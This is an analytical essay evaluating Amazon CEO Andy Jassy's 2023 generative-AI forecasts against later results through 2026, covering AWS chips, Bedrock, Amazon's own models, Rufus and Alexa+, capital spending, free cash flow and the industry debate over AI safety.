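The Anthropic deal was a far better answer to "What about Amazon?" than the letter had been. In April AWS had no partner comparable to OpenAI. Now a leading laboratory had agreed to build models on Amazon's chips, which would test them on much harder work than the benchmarks behind Jassy's figures. The deal also made the "neutral platform" less neutral, since Amazon would now profit if customers chose Claude over another supplier's model. Part of the new business was Amazon's own money coming back, because Anthropic would spend much of the billions it received on Amazon's computers.

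### "Tens of billions" in October

On 26 October, Jassy told shareholders that generative AI would bring AWS "tens of billions of dollars of revenue" over the next several years, as quoted by Jones (2023) in *Amazon's big Bedrock bet*. He had not given this figure in his April letter.

Jassy's forecast was unclear about whether the $20 billion was a total over five years or an annual figure to be reached by the end of that period. AWS's sales were running at $92 billion a year. A five-year total of $20 billion would average $4 billion a year, about 4% of that rate, which would make generative AI a useful new product line. Sales of $20 billion a year would be 22% of that rate, enough to change the business.

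Amazon also did not disclose how much revenue it already had from AI. Jassy called it "a pretty significant business" and said its growth had surprised the company, according to ChannelWeb's *Amazon Q3 2023 results*. (Jones attributed the first remark to Olsavsky.) Transport Topics' *Amazon Reports Q3 Revenue Gained 13% to $143.1 Billion* noted that it was unclear how much AI was adding to AWS's sales. Those sales grew 12%, the same rate as in the previous quarter, which showed no sign of a surge. Jassy pointed instead to several contracts that AWS had signed in September and that would take effect in October. He said that together they were worth more than all the deals AWS had reported for the third quarter, but he did not say how many involved AI.

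Jassy was more specific about Amazon's other businesses than he had been in April. Sellers could enter a few details and have a model write the rest of a product page, and advertisers could generate a background scene for a product photograph. Amazon had also previewed the larger Alexa model, which could handle several requests at once. These products and previews were modest compared with a promise to transform virtually every customer experience.

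Investors responded better than they had in the spring. Axios' *Amazon's Jassy* (2023) reports that the shares fell after the results came out, then rebounded by about 5% while Jassy was speaking. Jones put the gain at 7% the next day. The timing is better evidence of Jassy's influence than anything from 13 April, but he was also discussing cloud contracts, and Amazon had just reported that its profit had more than tripled. Tom Forte, an analyst quoted by Axios, thought Wall Street's enthusiasm for AI was already cooling, saying "Some of the bloom is coming off of the rose."

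## How the claims fared from 2024 to December 2026

### The later letters

On 11 April 2024 Jassy published the fuller account of AI he had promised shareholders a year earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy spotlights AI growth, space opportunities* (2024) reports that he divided the AI business into three parts. He described them to CNBC (2024) that morning as layers. The bottom layer is chips and model-building tools for companies that train their own models. The middle layer is Bedrock, for companies that adapt somebody else's model with their own data. The top layer is finished applications, most of which he still expected other companies to build.

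The 2023 letter had covered the same three layers in a few sentences. Jassy now said who would buy each one, and he reported that Bedrock had tens of thousands of customers.

Jassy's prediction about customer experiences also became stronger. In 2023 he said AI would "transform and improve" virtually all of them, and on CNBC a year later he still said "transform". In April 2025 he wrote that generative AI would "reinvent virtually every customer experience we know", and that this would take roughly more than a year or two but less than ten. By April 2026 he was writing that "every customer experience will be reinvented by AI". Reinvention is a harder standard to meet. A search box that understands long questions improves shopping, but people would have to shop quite differently for shopping to count as reinvented. On Jassy's timetable, nobody can call the prediction wrong until about 2035.

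### Chips and the cost of inference

In the 2026 letter, Jassy put the annual revenue run rate of Amazon's chips business above $20 billion, counting Trainium AI chips, Graviton general-purpose processors and Nitro networking cards. Two months earlier, Amazon had reported a run rate of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton alone, so part of the apparent doubling comes from adding Nitro. Neither figure separates AI chip revenue from the rest.

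Trainium's sales are better evidence. By February 2026 Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic was training Claude on a cluster of more than 500,000 of them. In April Jassy said that Trainium2 was largely sold out and that Trainium3, which had begun shipping that year, was nearly sold out. Anthropic, a leading laboratory, would not train its main product on chips that did not work. But Jassy also wrote that AWS could not meet all the demand for computing, and customers will take their second choice in a shortage. He acknowledged that "virtually all AI thus far" had run on Nvidia's chips.

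Jassy's later price claim was more modest. He wrote that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which means a given job costs about 23% less. In the 2023 letter he had promised savings of up to 70%, which would require 3.3 times as much work per dollar. The newer figure is much easier to believe and is close to what early Trainium customers reported.

Trainium has also taken over much of the work that Amazon once meant for Inferentia. Jassy wrote in 2026 that Bedrock ran most of its inference on Trainium. Amazon chooses the hardware behind Bedrock, so this is better evidence of Amazon's own costs than of customers' preferences. Trainium3SR, a system announced in December 2026, divides inference between two chips. A Trainium3 chip first reads the user's whole prompt and builds a working memory of it, and a second chip then generates the answer (Haranas, 2026,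 *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*). Reading the prompt allows many calculations at once, but each new token of the answer has to wait for the one before it, so a chip with a different design can speed up the second step.

The best reason to doubt that cheap inference had arrived is Jassy's own statement that it had become cheaper but was still "an order of magnitude too expensive", or about ten times, according to the Chinese translation in 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). He said this on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, and 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) dates the episode to 23 October 2026. He compared demand to a barbell, with AI laboratories buying enormous amounts of computing at one end and companies automating customer service and office processes at the other. In the middle was the software that companies already run their businesses on, and most of them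 had not yet added AI to it. He expected nearly all of that software to use inference heavily in five to seven years.

Jassy's 2023 forecast that inference would cost customers more than training is hard to assess. Inference has grown, but the AI laboratories that account for much of the demand also train models, and Amazon's published AI revenue figures do not separate inference from training. The ordinary business software that would make the forecast true for most companies is largely still to come.

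### Bedrock, Anthropic and OpenAI

Bedrock recovered from its slow start, and more than 100,000 companies used it by February 2026. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, and that the number of tokens it handled had grown nearly 17-fold. Amazon gave no starting figures for either. But according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Amazon described Bedrock as a multibillion-dollar service, so the growth did not start from almost nothing.

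Bedrock now offers OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, along with Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and several Chinese models. The lack of OpenAI's models was the biggest gap in its 2023 catalogue. On the October 2026 earnings call, Jassy predicted that six to eight comparable frontier models would exist within two or three years and that most companies would use several. He had given the same range in July 2023. AWS's early argument that customers would want a choice has held up well, and AWS no longer needs it to excuse the lack of OpenAI's models.

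Amazon paid for some of this position by investing in AI developers. 李's *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by April 2026 and may add up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets commercial targets. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon also invested in OpenAI, which in February 2026 committed to spend $100 billion on AWS services over eight years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026). In December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude on AWS equipment in their own data centres.

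### Amazon's own models

Amazon's own models did much worse. When CNBC asked Jassy in April 2024 how far behind they were, he gave no estimate. He called Anthropic's Claude 3 "the best model on the planet right now" and said that Amazon would keep building its Titan models. In his letter a year later, he instead promoted Nova, a newer family, for its low cost and fast responses. Amazon added Nova 2 models at the end of 2025.

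In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its Nova line of AI models, including the high-end Premier and Omni models, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Existing customers could keep using them, but Amazon was moving its researchers and computing power to a single new model. It had also closed its AGI Lab, a research group less than two years old.

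News of the wind-down came from Business Insider, which cited people familiar with the matter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). A shareholder proposal from the SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, incorrectly states that Amazon "announced" it. Amazon responded without disputing the main point. MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told reporters the company's range of models changes with customers' needs. 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型* reports that the spokesperson also said models remained among Amazon's most important work. That article adds that Amazon would keep supporting the smaller Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Sonic and two Nova tools for developers.

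The replacement, Ergo, arrived in December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 times as many as the Alexa group's 2022 model, and Amazon built it for programming and other long tasks. It is an open-weight model, so customers can download its parameters, change them and run it on their own machines. On Bedrock, it produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 chips. Amazon ranked it first or second on several public and internal benchmarks, according to Herrera (2026) in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that it "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone."

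Ergo makes commercial sense for AWS whether or not it is the best model available. It gives another option to customers who want an open-weight model they can modify but do not want a Chinese one, and many will rent AWS machines to run it. The 2023 letter had encouraged shareholders to expect more from Amazon's long experience with LLMs, but more than three years later Amazon still relied on its partners for the most capable models it sold.

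### Coding, shopping and Alexa

AWS folded CodeWhisperer into a broader assistant, Amazon Q Developer, in 2024. By 2026 Jassy was promoting Kiro, a coding agent that can suggest code but can also take a task from a team's backlog, work out what it involves and do it on its own.

Jassy's favourite example of the results is Bedrock. On the a16z podcast he said that six engineers had rebuilt its inference software in 76 days, a job that would once have taken 40 people a year. That is 456 person-days instead of 14,600, so he was claiming a 32-fold gain. The 40-person figure is a hypothetical estimate, and the project was probably not typical, since executives choose favourable examples for podcasts. Even a tenth of that gain would be larger than anything AWS claimed for CodeWhisperer in 2023.

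Across the rest of Amazon, Jassy counted "dozens" of generative AI applications in April 2024 and more than 1,000 a year later. More than 300 million customers used one of them, the shopping assistant Rufus, in 2025, and Amazon credited it with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales.

That would equal about 2% of the revenue of Amazon's two retail segments, a useful gain from one feature. But Amazon did not explain how it estimated the sales that would not have happened without Rufus. People who ask a shopping assistant for help may already be more likely to buy. Amazon's recommendation researchers found a similar problem in their older figures, which heavy buyers had distorted. Sales are also an odd measure of customer experience, since a better assistant might sometimes persuade people to buy less.

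The evidence on Alexa is mostly about availability. By February 2026 every customer in the United States could get Alexa+, the new version built on generative AI, for $19.99 a month or free with a Prime membership. The results announcement listed new abilities, such as answering a doorbell, but gave no figures for how often people used them or how often Alexa+ got things right. In October Jassy was still saying on the podcast that a winning Alexa would need its "brain" rewired.

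Amazon's Seller Assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, has better usage figures. Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*, reports that more than 90% of sellers had access to it, that hundreds of thousands actively used it and that they accepted over 90% of its recommendations. Amazon has millions of sellers, so most of those with access were probably not active users. The acceptance rate shows that users found the advice sensible. Comparing their profits with those of similar sellers who did not use the assistant would show whether it was.

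Amazon's experience with its own staff shows that AI use is a poor measure of benefit. According to the SOC Investment Group, the company shut down a leaderboard of employees' AI use in 2026 because the leaderboard encouraged them to run as many AI tasks as possible.

### Revenue, spending and the investors' objection

In April 2025 Jassy described AWS's AI revenue only as a "multi-billion-dollar" run rate. A year later he told shareholders it was above $15 billion, and by October 2026 it was above $25 billion. His October 2023 forecast came true within three years, even on the stricter reading that AI would bring AWS at least $20 billion a year.

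The cost was far higher than the 2023 letter suggested. Amazon's capital investments were $59 billion in 2022. It spent $128 billion in 2025 and expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of that is for AI data centres, though it also includes robots and satellites. As a result, free cash flow, the cash from operations left after buying property and equipment, turned negative.

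| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS run rate, all services | $115 billion* | $142 billion | $184 billion |
| AWS run rate, AI only | "multi-billion" (April 2025) | over $15 billion (early 2026) | over $25 billion |
| Amazon's free cash flow, previous 12 months | $38.2 billion | $11.2 billion | −$42.4 billion |

*Calculated from Amazon's reported growth rate.*

In its proposal, the SOC Investment Group asks Amazon to publish its returns on AI data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI laboratories. It also asks how much revenue Amazon would need to match its returns of the past ten years. The group argues that shareholders are "flying blind" without these figures. It notes that Amazon has a further $267 billion of commitments not on its balance sheet.

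Jassy told shareholders in April that Amazon was not spending $200 billion, its plan at the time, "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the new capacity. GeekWire read the letter as a defence of Amazon's big bets and a plea for patience. Amazon's shares rose more than 5% that day. By October AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, nearly all of 2027's and much of 2028's, and its backlog of signed orders had reportedly reached $578 billion.

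His second answer is that AWS pays for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. On the podcast he said that most server contracts last five years and usually break even after three.

Such a business can lose cash even when every investment makes money. Suppose that each $3 spent earns $1 a year for five years, starting the year after. A company that spends $3 billion, $6 billion and $12 billion in successive years will have net outflows of $3 billion, $5 billion and $9 billion. Each investment eventually returns $5 for every $3, but the annual outflow keeps growing as long as spending keeps doubling. Negative free cash flow is therefore weak evidence that the investments are bad. But terrible investments would produce the same early losses, which is the SOC Investment Group's best argument for asking for more detail.

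AWS's profits support Jassy so far. Amazon reported that AWS revenue grew 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and that AWS operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. But operating income spreads a chip's cost over its expected life, which Jassy puts at five to six years. If better chips make the old ones unprofitable sooner, today's reported profits are overstated. Amazon is speeding up that process with its own chips, since Jassy says Trainium3 has 30–40% better price-performance than Trainium2.

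The backlog also depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which Amazon helps to fund. Together they have promised to spend more than $200 billion, which is over a third of the backlog if it includes both commitments in full. Jassy wrote in April that each reportedly had a revenue run rate approaching $30 billion, but both also have other computing bills and need their sales to keep growing.

Investors were less patient in October than in April. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, when its overall results missed analysts' expectations. Jassy responded with a larger forecast. He said AWS would grow about 40% in each of the next two years and pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years would take growth of about 18% a year, and reaching it in five would take 40% a year. He also expected capital spending to rise significantly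 again in 2027.

### Jobs and safeguards

In 2023 Jassy had discussed AI and job cuts separately, but in a June 2025 memo he told employees that he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. He repeated the point on the a16z podcast, saying that smaller teams would do the same work in future because models could do 80% of it. Amazon set aside $730 million for severance in the last quarter of 2025, but did not attribute those job losses to AI or any other cause in its results announcement.

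The 2023 letter also left out the risks of more powerful models, which became a major issue for AI companies in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him, according to 李's article on the safety debate. The heads of Nvidia and Meta argued that each company should judge and control the risks for itself.

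On 17 September Amazon took a position between the two. IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026) reports that its spokesperson Tom Parnell said the company saw no need to choose between progress and safety, and that developers should release models only when they are ready and safe to use. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) put the main demand in its headline. Parnell also expected the industry to work with governments on suitable protections. He did not call for a slowdown. Almost any developer could agree with his position, because he did not say who should do the testing or what result should stop a release.

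Amazon had a lot to lose from a slowdown, because it had sold computing capacity years ahead to the labs that were proposing one. Its executives have since focused on risks that companies can manage while they keep building. In October Jassy called cybersecurity the most urgent threat, ahead of more exotic scenarios in which AI destroys humanity. In November Matt Garman, who now runs AWS, argued that AI safety could not rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold (Moore, 2026, *Get the foundation right*).

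About a week later AWS launched Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's written rules for an AI agent into limits that software enforces every time. Haranas describes these limits as mathematically proven. The proof can show that an agent stayed within the rules, but the customer still has to think of the right rules.
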